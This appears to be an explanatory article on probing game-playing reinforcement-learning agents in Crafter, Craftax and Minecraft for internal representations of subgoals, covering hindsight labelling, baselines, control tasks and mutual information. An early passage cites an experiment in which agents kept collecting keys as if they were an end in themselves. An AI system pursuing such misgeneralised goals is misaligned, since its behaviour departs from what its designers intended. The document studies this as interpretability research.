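# Probing Game-Playing Agents for Representations of Intermediate Goals

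## Crafting games, trained agents and probes

Crafter, Craftax and Minecraft are games in which a player gathers materials, makes tools from them and uses the tools to get better materials. Researchers train agents on these games by reinforcement learning. A neural network plays a great many episodes, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that it collects more reward. A well-trained agent does things in a workable order, such as cutting wood before mining stone and making an iron pickaxe before mining diamonds. To find out what in the network produces this order, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that predict a chosen fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally for a given input).

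An agent holds some wood and a wooden pickaxe, sees stone near the edge of its view, and walks towards it. Some pattern in its activations may represent "get stone" and guide the walk. If the agent goes after stone because stone makes a better pickaxe possible, then stone is a subgoal, an intermediate outcome pursued for the sake of a later one. But training may instead have produced a reactive policy, which picks each action afresh from what is on the screen and carries no chosen target forward in time. A rule like "if holding a pickaxe and stone is in view, step towards the stone" would produce the same walk.

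*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper treats how far networks without a built-in planner do this as an open question. It lists tools and resources among the things that help with almost any final goal, and describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. The agents were trained with more boxes than keys. When tested with more keys than boxes, they kept collecting keys, most of which no longer opened anything. They behaved as if keys were an end in themselves, but behaviour alone cannot settle whether they internally represented keys as a goal.

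### The rules of Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a fast, two-dimensional simplification of Minecraft. Every episode takes place in a newly generated world of 64 by 64 cells, so memorising a sequence of moves does not help. The agent sees an area 9 cells wide and 7 high, centred on itself, which is about 1.5 per cent of the map. It receives a small colour image that shows this area and, below it, the player's inventory and levels of health, food, water and rest (later papers also call rest "energy").

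At each step the agent picks one of 17 actions. Four move the agent, and "do" acts on whatever is in front of it, such as a tree, a cow or a zombie. Most of the others place an object or make a particular tool. Trying to make something without the right materials has no effect.

Food, water and energy run down over time. The player restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking from a lake and sleeping. Health has a maximum of 9 and falls when any of the three reaches zero. It recovers when the player is not hungry, thirsty or tired. Monsters also reduce health. The episode ends when health reaches zero, when the player walks into lava, or after 10,000 steps.

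Crafter has 22 achievements. Some, such as drinking water or waking up after sleeping, are mostly independent of the others. The rest have prerequisites, and *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts up to eight levels of dependency. The steps in the deepest chain are to collect wood, place a table, make a wooden pickaxe, collect stone, make a stone pickaxe, collect iron, make an iron pickaxe, and collect a diamond. Making the iron pickaxe also requires coal and a nearby furnace, which is built from stone.

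The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also receives −0.1 for each point of health it loses and 0.1 for each point it regains.

This rule makes it hard to tell whether an agent is taking a step as a means to a later one. Each of the eight steps in the diamond chain gives a reward of 1 the first time, so an agent that makes a stone pickaxe may be on its way to iron or may just be collecting the reward for the pickaxe. Repeated steps are less ambiguous because they give no further reward. The iron pickaxe and the iron sword each use up iron, so an agent that makes both has to find a second piece, which gives no reward by itself. The same is true of a second table beside a distant cave, or a drink at full health after the first drink of the episode. These repeats are a good place to look for subgoals in Crafter, though most of the obvious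 labels (next tool, next achievement) fall on rewarded steps.

A second complication is that inventory and health are normally part of the observation. The agent never has to remember how much wood it holds, so finding "three wood" in its activations may mean only that the network passed the input along. The screen does not list the achievements already unlocked, so the agent has to infer them from the rewards it has received, as Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*. A pickaxe in the inventory shows that the agent has unlocked the achievement for making one, but a cow eaten 300 steps ago leaves no mark there. Separately from the observation, Crafter provides researchers with exact inventory counts, achievement counts and map coordinates, which they can use as labels for a probe.

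### Craftax and Minecraft

Crafter is slow by current standards. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrites it to run entirely on a graphics processor, about 250 times faster, and calls the result Craftax-Classic. This version keeps the 22 achievements and the 17 actions. It can also replace the image with a symbolic observation of 1,345 numbers, which encode the contents of each visible cell, followed by the inventory, the health and the rest of the player's condition. A symbolic agent receives its wood count as a number, whereas an agent that plays from pixels has to learn to read it from the image. Because a probe could recover the wood count from the symbolic input without any agent, probing results need to be compared with the observation baseline, which is the same probe trained on the raw input.

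The same paper presents the full Craftax, a much larger game. It has nine floors connected by ladders, 43 actions, armour, spells, and potions whose effects are shuffled every episode, so an agent must learn what each one does and remember it. Each achievement gives a reward of 1, 3, 5 or 8 according to difficulty, because with a flat reward of 1 the agents tended to die soon after entering the dungeons and learned to stay out. (The text gives the number of achievements as 65, but the paper's list has 67, and the rewards for those 67 add up to the stated maximum of 226.) In late 2025, *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reported that the best agent averaged 18 per cent of that maximum, so probes on Craftax agents mostly cover the early game.

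Minecraft is three-dimensional and far slower to simulate than Crafter or Craftax-Classic. Matthews and colleagues measured MineRL, a research version of Minecraft, at 133 steps per second, a figure they consider generous, against 1,580 for Crafter and 405,618 for Craftax-Classic. The agents in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) played through mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second and learned to make diamond tools, which can take a proficient human more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. They learned first from videos of people playing and then from reward, so if a probe finds something like a target in such an agent, it may have come from imitating human players.

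### Inside the agent

The agents in most of these studies have three parts. An encoder turns the observation into a list of activations. The policy uses these to compute a probability for each action, and the critic uses them to compute the value, a single number that estimates the reward still to come. In the agent of Moon and colleagues, the policy and the critic are each one linear layer on top of a shared encoder. Matthews and colleagues use separate networks for the policy and the critic. This difference affects where to put a probe, because information it finds in a separate critic may not be available to the policy.

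The value counts later rewards for less. With R₁ for the next reward, R₂ for the one after it, and so on, it estimates the average of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is slightly below 1. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, use 0.99 for an agent trained in Craftax-Classic. At that setting a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent.

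Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard algorithm for training both parts. It lets the current policy play for a while and then estimates, for each action taken, the advantage A: roughly, how much better things went than the critic had predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within limits. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO adjusts the policy to raise the average of

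min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.10 and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.12. The critic, meanwhile, learns to predict the rewards more closely.

This procedure doesn't include subgoals, but it can still produce behaviour that looks like pursuing them. Suppose that picking up a second piece of iron is often followed, 30 steps later, by an iron sword and its reward. The critic comes to assign a higher value to situations where the agent has the iron, so picking it up gets a positive advantage and the policy does it more often. The network never needs to compute anything that represents the sword. If a trained agent does represent its next target, that representation is a by-product of training, and researchers have to show that it exists.

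An agent's progress in the game also limits what a probe can find. Hafner's PPO agents, trained for one million steps, made a wooden pickaxe in 21.1 per cent of their training episodes and an iron one in none. Naderi and colleagues' agent, trained for ten billion steps, made an iron pickaxe in 96.6 per cent of episodes and collected a diamond in 30.5 per cent.

That last agent has no memory. It computes everything from the current observation, so once training is over the same observation always produces the same activations. An agent with memory also carries something forward. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, write this as

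mₜ = μ(oₜ, aₜ, mₜ₋₁)

which means that a learned function μ computes the new memory from the latest observation, the latest action and the previous memory. In a recurrent network this memory is the hidden state. Matthews and colleagues trained PPO agents of both kinds, and the one with memory got further into Craftax.

An agent without memory cannot choose stone as a subgoal and keep it across steps, because nothing carries over from one step to the next except what the screen shows. It may still compute something like "stone next" when it maps the screen to an action, but it would have to compute this again from the next screen. Only an agent with memory can keep a target once it is out of view.

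### What a probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the tool for image classifiers and compared it to a thermometer that one can push into any layer. A linear probe takes the activations h of a layer and computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row per possible answer, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The researcher fits W and b on recorded examples with known answers. The network under study stays frozen, so the measurement does not alter it.

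For example, suppose a layer has two activations, h = (2, 1), and the possible answers are stone, cow and water. If the fitted probe has weights (1, 0) for stone, (0, 1) for cow and (0, 0) for water, with all offsets zero, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides by their sum, 11.11. The probe therefore assigns probability 0.665 to stone, 0.245 to cow and 0.090 to water. During fitting, the penalty would be −ln 0.665, or 0.41, if the right answer was stone, and 1.41 if it was cow. Fitting adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty. For a quantity such as health, the probe can be a linear regression on h.

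A good score means that a linear classifier can get the answer out of that layer, not that the layer added any information. Alain and Bengio stress that each layer of a feed-forward network can hold at most as much information about a label as the layer before it, but how easy that information is to use changes from layer to layer. A good score also doesn't show that the rest of the agent uses the same pattern, because the probe has its own weights and can pick up a fact that the policy ignores.

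### State, need and target

A probe that succeeds on a crafting agent may have detected any of three things, and researchers' label names do not always distinguish them.

A current-state variable is a fact about the game at the present moment, such as having three pieces of wood or a water level of 2. In Crafter, most of these facts are visible on the screen.

A need is what the current state makes worth doing. A lake is worth more to an agent at a water level of 2 than at 9, and more still if its health is also low. Naderi and colleagues measure this kind of need by comparing the critic's value with water in view and with the water edited out of the observation, at different levels of thirst and health. Unlike the water level alone, a need links that number to something in the world that would help. But it is still a function of the present situation, so an agent can register thirst with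 perfect accuracy and have no target.

A target is the particular thing the agent goes for next, such as a lake when a cow was also within reach. Researchers label the target using what the agent went on to do in the recording.

An agent's state and needs often reveal its next target. An agent with a wooden pickaxe and no stone will very likely collect stone next, because Crafter's chain leaves it few other ways to progress. A probe that predicts "stone" may therefore only be detecting the pickaxe. Moments when the situation doesn't settle the target are a better test, such as when food and water are both low and the cow and the lake are equally near. If the agent has no memory, two such moments with identical screens produce identical activations, and a probe can at best learn how often the agent goes each way. A recurrent agent's hidden states can differ even when the screens match, so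 a probe that could predict from them which way the agent will go would have found information that the current screen does not contain.

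## Choosing what the probe should predict

Training a probe requires a correct label for every recorded step. The game provides labels for wood or health, but researchers usually have to infer the agent's target from later play. The choice of label also limits what an accurate probe can show. For example, predicting health accurately doesn't show that the agent represents a subgoal.

### The candidate labels

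Inventory and health are the easiest labels to obtain. For an agent that plays from pixels, probing for them tests whether the encoder has learned to extract information shown on the screen. Map coordinates and past achievements are a harder test because the screen doesn't show them, so the agent has to keep track of them.

Researchers can define a need by drawing a line through a current-state variable, such as "food below half". Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built the line into the game itself. Their ForageWorld is a survival game based on Craftax, and its reward at each step is

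0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where "sign" is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. (The paper's text has the reward positive only when all four levels are above half, but the formula still gives 0.3 when one of them is below.) An agent whose food drops from 6 to 4 loses 0.2 per step, so it has a reason to treat the two levels differently. In Crafter nothing changes at 5, so a line there would be the researcher's own invention. Either way, the label is still a fact about the present moment.

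Moon and colleagues label each step t of an episode with the next achievement, meaning the first one the agent unlocks at step t or later.

Labels for the next item gathered and the next item crafted work the same way but also count repeats. When an agent is cutting wood for a pickaxe, the gathering label is "wood" and the crafting label is "wooden pickaxe". The crafting label is more interesting while the agent still lacks materials. If a probe could predict the tool better than the observation baseline at that point, the activations would contain some information about what the wood is for.

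A more specific label is the next square the agent interacts with. When three trees are in view, the gathering label is "wood" whichever one the agent heads for, but the square label identifies a particular tree. A probe can't infer which tree from the inventory, though it can often do so from distance, since the nearest tree is a good guess. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) label every square of the board in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. One of their labels gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it will not.

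A probe can be trained to predict the agent's future position, which doesn't require a list of events. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use the agent's displacement over a chosen number of future steps as the label. This label exists for almost every step, but it doesn't indicate why the agent is moving. An agent that will be beside a lake in 50 steps may be going to drink, chasing a cow or running from a zombie.

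Labels further ahead are harder to predict. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports probes that predict the next N moves of a language model in a navigation task with four possible moves. The best probe was right 66.49 per cent of the time for one move and 7.3 per cent for a sequence of five. The five-move figure is well above the 0.1 per cent or so expected from random guessing, but below the roughly 13 per cent expected if every later move were as easy to predict as the first.

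The experimenter can also assign the goal. *AMAGO* (2023) introduces a "directed" version of Crafter that rewards the agent only for completing the next step of an instruction. The goal is then known before the agent acts, and the label is still "stone" if a zombie kills the agent on its way there. However, the instruction is part of the agent's input, so a probe may find only a copy of it, as with the inventory. A stricter experiment would name and reward only the iron pickaxe, then probe for wood, stone and coal as intermediate goals. Because the experimenter would not have assigned those goals, their labels would have to be inferred from the agent's play.

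### Labelling in hindsight

Labeling earlier events by what happened later is an established technique for training agents. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) takes an episode in which the agent failed to reach its goal and replays it with the goal replaced by the state the agent did reach, so the episode becomes an example of how to reach that state. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) defines hindsight as the capacity to use information about how far an agent achieved one goal while it was pursuing another. In both cases the researchers know what the agent was trying to do because they gave it the goal, whereas for an ordinary Crafter agent they know only the outcome.

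For a probe, the procedure is as follows.

1. Let the agent play many episodes with its weights frozen. At every step, save the observation, the activations and the game's exact inventory and achievement counts.
2. Decide what counts as an event, and find the events by comparing the counts at neighbouring steps. If the wood count rises, the agent has gathered wood. If a pickaxe appears, it has crafted one.
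3. Go through each episode backwards from the last step. Give each step the event met most recently on the way back, which is the next event in playing order. The step on which an event happens gets that event.
4. Decide what to do with the steps after the last event.

The log below is invented, with the walks and fights shortened. Earlier in the episode the agent collected wood and placed a table, and it now holds one piece of wood. Making a pickaxe uses one piece.

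| Step | What happens | Next achievement | Next item gathered | Next item crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks towards a tree | make wooden pickaxe | wood | wooden pickaxe |
| 2 | Collects a second piece of wood | make wooden pickaxe | wood | wooden pickaxe |
| 3 | Walks to the table | make wooden pickaxe | stone | wooden pickaxe |
| 4 | Makes a wooden pickaxe (first time) | make wooden pickaxe | stone | wooden pickaxe |
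| 5 | Walks towards stone | eat cow | stone | none |
| 6 | Eats a cow that has wandered into its path (first time) | eat cow | stone | none |
| 7 | Walks towards stone | collect stone | stone | none |
| 8 | Collects stone (first time) | collect stone | stone | none |
| 9 | Walks back towards the table | none | none | none |
| 10 | A zombie attacks and the agent dies | none | none | none |

For the gathering label, the backward pass finds nothing at steps 10 and 9. It reaches the stone at step 8 and labels steps 8 to 3 "stone", then reaches the wood at step 2 and labels steps 2 and 1 "wood". The labels can change after every event, so a probe that learned only one answer per episode would do badly.

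Steps 9 and 10 have no later event. Moon and colleagues use labels 0 to 21, one for each achievement, so they have no label for such steps. Bush and colleagues keep these steps and label them "never". In Crafter, a "none" label could mean that the agent died on its way to something or that it reached the step limit. It is worth at least separating these two cases.

### What "next achievement" leaves out

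At steps 1 and 2 of the log, the agent walks to a tree and cuts it. The next-achievement label is "make wooden pickaxe" because the agent had already collected its first wood, so gathering more does not count as a new achievement. But the agent already had enough wood for that pickaxe. The second piece is useful only for something later, such as a stone pickaxe, which takes wood as well as stone.

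The log is a minor case, but the problem grows as an episode goes on. Hafner notes that the player has to repeat several of the early tasks, such as collecting resources, to get further. Suppose an agent has unlocked the easy achievements and the next one it unlocks is "collect iron". Every trip for more wood, every drink and every night's sleep before the first iron then gets that label. These unrewarded repeats are the best place to look for subgoals, but they get no label of their own.

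If the probe predicts the next item gathered, the labels again include repeated collections, but they also include accidental ones. Hafner describes agents that dig tunnels and break through walls to surprise skeletons. Each block of stone they remove can end up in the inventory, so the label may be "stone" when the agent's target is on the other side of the wall.

### When the outcome was not the target

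At step 5 the agent is walking towards stone, but its next achievement is eating a cow. Cows move at random in Crafter, and this one happened to get in the way. Hindsight labelling therefore labels step 5 with the goal of eating a cow. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same kind of error in training. In its example, Alice plays a game badly but wins because her teammate Megan is strong, and a simple learning rule then makes all of Alice's moves more likely, including the mistakes.

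A cow that the agent meets by chance can raise or lower a probe's score. If the cow was out of view at step 5, the probe could not have predicted the encounter from anything in the agent, so it is marked wrong even if the activations represented "stone" perfectly. If the cow was already next to the agent, the probe can predict "eat cow" correctly from the cow's position alone, even if the activations don't represent any target.

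Interruptions cause the opposite mistake, in which the label misses a target the agent had. At step 9 the agent has wood and stone and is walking towards the table, quite possibly to make a stone pickaxe, but the zombie turns the label into "none". Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) describe a real case from the team game Dota 2 in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*. They trained small networks to predict upcoming events from the hidden state of OpenAI Five, an agent that had reached professional level. In one match the networks predicted that the agent's team would attack a certain tower, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy came to defend the tower. If the attack never took place, a label based on the finished game would count the earlier prediction as an error, although it may have been right about what the agent was doing at the time.

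Dropping the steps before a death to avoid this introduces another bias. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls it survivorship bias. If a random event can stop a robot from reaching a goal, hindsight sampling picks that goal only when the event did not occur. In the paper's example, a robot can take a long, safe path or a short path through a square that has a 75 per cent chance of stopping it. When trained on hindsight goals, the robot overestimates the value of the short path and takes it.

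Suppose an agent at a certain spot sets out for iron 50 times and for water 50 times, and dies on 20 of the iron trips before anything else happens. If the researcher drops those 20, 30 iron trips and 50 water trips remain. A well-fitted probe will then put the chance of iron at 37.5 per cent, although the agent went for it half the time. The more dangerous a target is, the more the labels will understate how often the agent pursues it.

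*Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that hindsight relabelling is biased when the environment involves chance and unbiased when it is deterministic. The result is about training agents to reach goals and has not been proved for probes, but the same reasoning applies. Sokoban is deterministic, whereas in Crafter a cow or zombie can happen to block the agent's way. Hindsight labels are more accurate in Sokoban as a result, so a lower probe score in Crafter does not necessarily mean that the agent has less of a plan.

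Delays between choosing a goal and reaching it also make the labels less accurate. In Crafter, a sapling may take many hundreds of steps to be ready to harvest. In ForageWorld, trained agents ate about once every 95 steps, so if "eat" were the only event, the agent would be doing something else during most of the steps with that label. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied which food patch an agent returned to, they dated the choice to 50 steps before it ate. Some cut-off is necessary, but the agent may have chosen the patch 80 steps before eating or only 10, and the recording alone doesn't show which.

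Raiman and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by letting the label fade with distance. Each kind of event has its own label y, computed backwards through the game:

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, and γ is slightly below 1. They set γ to 1 − 1/900, so an event two minutes away gets about 0.37. With γ = 0.9 in the invented log, step 5 gets 0.9 for the cow and 0.73 for the stone, so the chance meeting no longer removes the stone from the label. An event that never comes gets 0, without a separate "none" label. The pickaxe that the agent might have made after step 9 therefore still gets 0, and a low value can mean that an event is unlikely or that it is distant.

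### Whose episodes supply the labels

Bush and colleagues labeled episodes that the probed agent had played, using 3,000 to train the probe and 1,000 to test it. In the *Supplementary Material for Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, Moon and colleagues report that they trained a separate expert agent with their own improved method and recorded 215,578 states from its play. They drew 50,000 of these states to train the probe and 10,000 to test it. They then passed the states through the encoder of the agent under study and had the probe predict which achievement the expert unlocked next.

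An expert with a pickaxe and a water level of 4 might go for stone when the agent under study, in the same position, would have gone to drink. The label would still be "stone". A probe that predicts it correctly has used the studied agent's representation of the scene to predict the expert's behaviour. If the probe fails, the studied agent's activations may still clearly represent "water". This matters less if the two agents behave similarly, but a researcher would have to measure how similar they are.

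*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example of a network that represents another agent's subgoal. Expert agents visited coloured squares in a prescribed order, so the experimenters knew each expert's current subgoal without having to infer it from later moves. A separate model learned to predict the experts' next actions and observations without being told the subgoals. Linear probes could still read the expert's subgoal from this model's activations. With four possible subgoals, accuracy rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network, and the probes grew more confident as the expert's moves revealed its destination. The model was processing recordings of the experts, not acting in the environment itself, and Kobayashi and colleagues describe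 what they found as a belief about the expert's goals.

One practical reason to use an expert is that weak agents produce few examples of the later steps. Hafner's PPO agents collected stone in 3.0 per cent of their training episodes and coal in 0.4 per cent. In his recordings of 100 episodes by five human experts, the players collected iron in 53 per cent and a diamond in 12 per cent, but labels from those recordings would describe what people do next. Raiman and colleagues preferred the agent's own current play, warning that a collection of saved games might generalise poorly and fail to capture how the agent reconsiders its plan.

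A compromise is to take a starting position from the expert's game and let the agent under study play on from there. The researcher copies the game at that position, runs it forward many times with different random seeds, and counts how often the agent reaches each possible goal first. If it collects stone first in 85 runs out of 100 and meets a cow first in the other 15, the encounters with the cow were probably due to chance. This is more complicated for an agent with memory, because its hidden state at the starting position comes from observations produced by the expert's moves, and the agent may never have reached that position by itself.

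## Training the probe and choosing what to compare it with

Suppose a probe on a Crafter agent's activations correctly predicts the next item gathered at 78 per cent of steps. That figure alone is weak evidence that the agent represents its next goal. The agent may gather stone most of the time, the next item may be predictable from the inventory, or the probe may have been trained on nearly identical frames. Careful data splitting addresses the last possibility, and comparisons with other probes address the first two.

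### Fitting and scoring the probe

The researcher freezes the agent, records its play and chooses which activations to probe. The usual choices are the encoder output, the hidden state if the agent has one, and a layer from each network if the policy and the critic are separate. Bush and colleagues fitted separate probes to each of their Sokoban agent's three layers. That agent's activations keep the layout of the board, so the smallest probes read only the 32 activations at one square. Each has 160 parameters, so it can memorise little of the training data.

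Neighbouring frames are nearly identical and usually have the same label. If the researcher randomly assigns 80 per cent of frames to training and 20 per cent to testing, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the two frames beside a given test frame is in the training set. The probe can then score well by memorising the label that goes with a particular clump of trees. To prevent this, the researcher should put all the frames from an episode in the same set. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, split recordings of recurrent agents 70 to 30 by episode. In Crafter, each episode has its own world, so splitting by episode also separates the worlds. Sokoban levels can recur across episodes, and Bush and colleagues took their test levels from a different collection.

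The researcher also needs a third group of episodes for choosing the layer and the probe's settings, because picking the best layer on the test data can make noise look like a weak result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports probes that predict whether language models answer medical questions correctly. They are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the best layer for one combination of model and writing style reached 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the signal was genuine.

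The researcher needs to deal with rare classes before fitting the probe. If an agent collects coal as rarely as Hafner's PPO agents did, 1,000 episodes will contain about four with coal, and a 70 to 30 split will leave about one for testing. The researcher then has to record more play, merge coal with another class or drop it. If there are enough examples, giving more weight to errors on rare classes can stop the common classes from dominating the fit. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this and reports balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that the probe gets right, averaged over the classes. However, a probe fitted with such weights overstates the probability of rare events.

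Plain accuracy can hide a large difference between two probes. Take 1,000 invented test steps, of which 900 have the label "wood", 90 "stone" and 10 "iron". A probe that always answers "wood" is 90 per cent accurate. Another gets 855 of the wood steps right, 63 of the stone and 5 of the iron, for an accuracy of 92.3 per cent. Macro F1 separates them better. For each class,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

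where precision is the share of the probe's "stone" answers that are right, and recall is the share of real stone steps that it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average over classes. The first probe gets 0.95 for wood and 0 for the others, so its macro F1 is 0.32. If the second probe's errors are 45 wood steps and 5 iron steps called "stone", and 27 stone steps called "wood", its macro F1 is 0.75.

The probability a probe gives with each answer is also worth reporting, because accuracy treats "stone" at 0.51 the same as "stone" at 0.99. The average penalty from the fitting procedure (−ln of the probability given to the right answer) distinguishes them. Error bars on any of these scores should come from resampling whole episodes, since 500 frames of one walk are closer to one observation than to 500. Bush and colleagues fitted the probe from five random starts, which measures only the variation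 due to fitting. Finding out whether another training run would produce the same representation requires training more agents.

### What each comparison rules out

The cheapest comparison is with the most common class. If the agent gathers stone next at 41 per cent of steps, a probe that always answers "stone" gets 41 per cent. Allchin rescales accuracy to take account of this:

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

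A score of 78 per cent over a majority of 41 per cent is a recovery of 0.63.

A linear probe on the observation tests whether the label was already readable from the agent's input. This baseline is strong when the agent receives a symbolic observation, which includes the inventory, but weak when the agent plays from pixels, because a linear probe on pixels can't easily recognise a tree that may appear anywhere on the screen. Almost any trained encoder will beat it in that case. The researcher can make the comparison fairer by giving the baseline the symbolic version of the same screen.

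A nonlinear probe on the observation, such as a small neural network, tests whether the label can be predicted from a combination of visible facts. "Stone next" may require a pickaxe in the inventory, stone nearby and no zombie in between, and a linear probe can only add up separate contributions from these facts. If the nonlinear probe is as accurate as the probe on the activations, reading the agent's activations predicts the label no better than training a network on the observation alone.

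Running the same probe on a network with the agent's architecture but random weights tests whether the agent's training improved the probe's accuracy. Random layers already mix the inputs in nonlinear ways, and a random recurrent network carries traces of earlier inputs forward. Either effect can help a linear probe. If the probe does no better on the trained agent's activations, its accuracy comes from the architecture rather than the training.

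To test the probe and the procedure, the researcher shuffles the training labels and refits the probe. Any score above chance points to a leak or to lucky selection. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses a variant in which the control probe receives the true state of the environment and predicts shuffled targets. This gives a single reference error for comparing different models. But because the control doesn't use the models' activations, it can't show how easily a probe could memorise labels from them.

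*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how well a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed at this control task only by recognising the word and memorising its label. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored only 0.1 points higher on the real task, at 97.3, but 21.6 points higher on the control task, at 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's real and control scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. A control task for Crafter could assign a random item to each combination of inventory counts, so that,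 for example, every step with two pieces of wood and no pickaxe gets the label "coal".

This control doesn't account for the usual order of goals in a game. Early steps tend to have the label "wood" and late ones "iron", so a probe can do fairly well by tracking how far the episode has progressed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where the label depends on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had picked up more than position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swaps whole label sequences between examples, which preserves the order and duration of the labels. On a bracket-matching task, its control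 probes averaged between 0.2415 and 0.2432, close to the 0.2423 from guessing by position alone, while the real probes reached 1.000. In Crafter, swapping the label sequences of two episodes would keep the usual progression from wood to iron but break the link with what the agent was doing.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to choosing probes by selectivity. They argue that the best probe for measuring how much information the activations contain is the one that predicts best, even if it can memorise. They are right about measuring information, but a researcher who wants to know whether the policy could easily use a fact has reason to prefer a simple probe. In the agent of Moon and colleagues, the policy is a single linear layer on the encoder output, so it could use anything a linear probe can read there. A study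 should report results from both the best-predicting probe and a simple one.

### What an agent without memory can add

Write G for the next target, O for the current observation and H for the activations. The mutual information I(G;H) measures, in bits, how much knowing H reduces uncertainty about G on average. I(G;H|O) is the further reduction for someone who already knows O. The information in O and H together can be added up in either order:

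I(G;O) + I(G;H|O) = I(G;H) + I(G;O|H)

An agent without memory computes H from O alone. Anyone who knows O can run the frozen network and obtain H, so I(G;H|O) = 0. The last term can't be negative. It follows that

I(G;H) ≤ I(G;O)

The same holds for accuracy. Attaching the agent's encoder to the front of any probe on the activations turns it into a probe on the observation, so the best possible probe on the observation is at least as accurate as the best one on the activations.

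Pimentel and colleagues apply this reasoning, known as the data-processing inequality, to the language model BERT, whose activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They conclude that research should focus on how easily a probe can extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a way to define ease of extraction, and illustrates it with an encrypted message that contains the sender's plans. A reader with neither the key nor unlimited computing power can't get at the plans. Decrypting the message doesn't increase its mutual information with the plans, but it makes that information usable.

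An encoder can do something similar for "stone next". If a linear probe gets 78 per cent from the activations and 70 per cent from the observation, the network has combined visible facts into a form that is easier for a linear probe to use. That form may represent a target, but it may equally represent "holding a pickaxe with stone two squares away", which would also be useful to a reactive policy.

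In practice, a probe on the activations can still beat a nonlinear probe on the observation, because neither probe is the best possible. Pimentel and colleagues found something similar with BERT, whose activations should contain at least as much information about parts of speech as a simple word embedding (a list of numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs). Their estimates nevertheless favoured the embedding in six of eleven languages, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to imperfect probes and limited data. If the activations of an agent without memory appear to contain information that the observation lacks, the researcher should suspect the probe on the observation.

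### What memory can add

In an agent with memory, H also depends on earlier observations and actions, so I(G;H|O) can exceed zero. For example, the hungry, thirsty agent that is equally near a cow and a lake might go to each half the time when it sees such screens. If a probe on the hidden state predicts either choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, the hidden state supplies at least 0.53 bits about the choice, out of a possible 1, that the screen does not. A reactive policy does not use a stored choice, so this excess is the quantity of interest.

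But the excess can also come from remembered facts. The agent may remember a second lake that it passed ten steps ago and that is now just off the screen, and a probe that detects this memory will predict "water" more often. The agent may also remember past achievements. If it has already eaten a cow, "eat cow" can't be its next achievement, so a memory of the meal improves the prediction even if the agent has no target.

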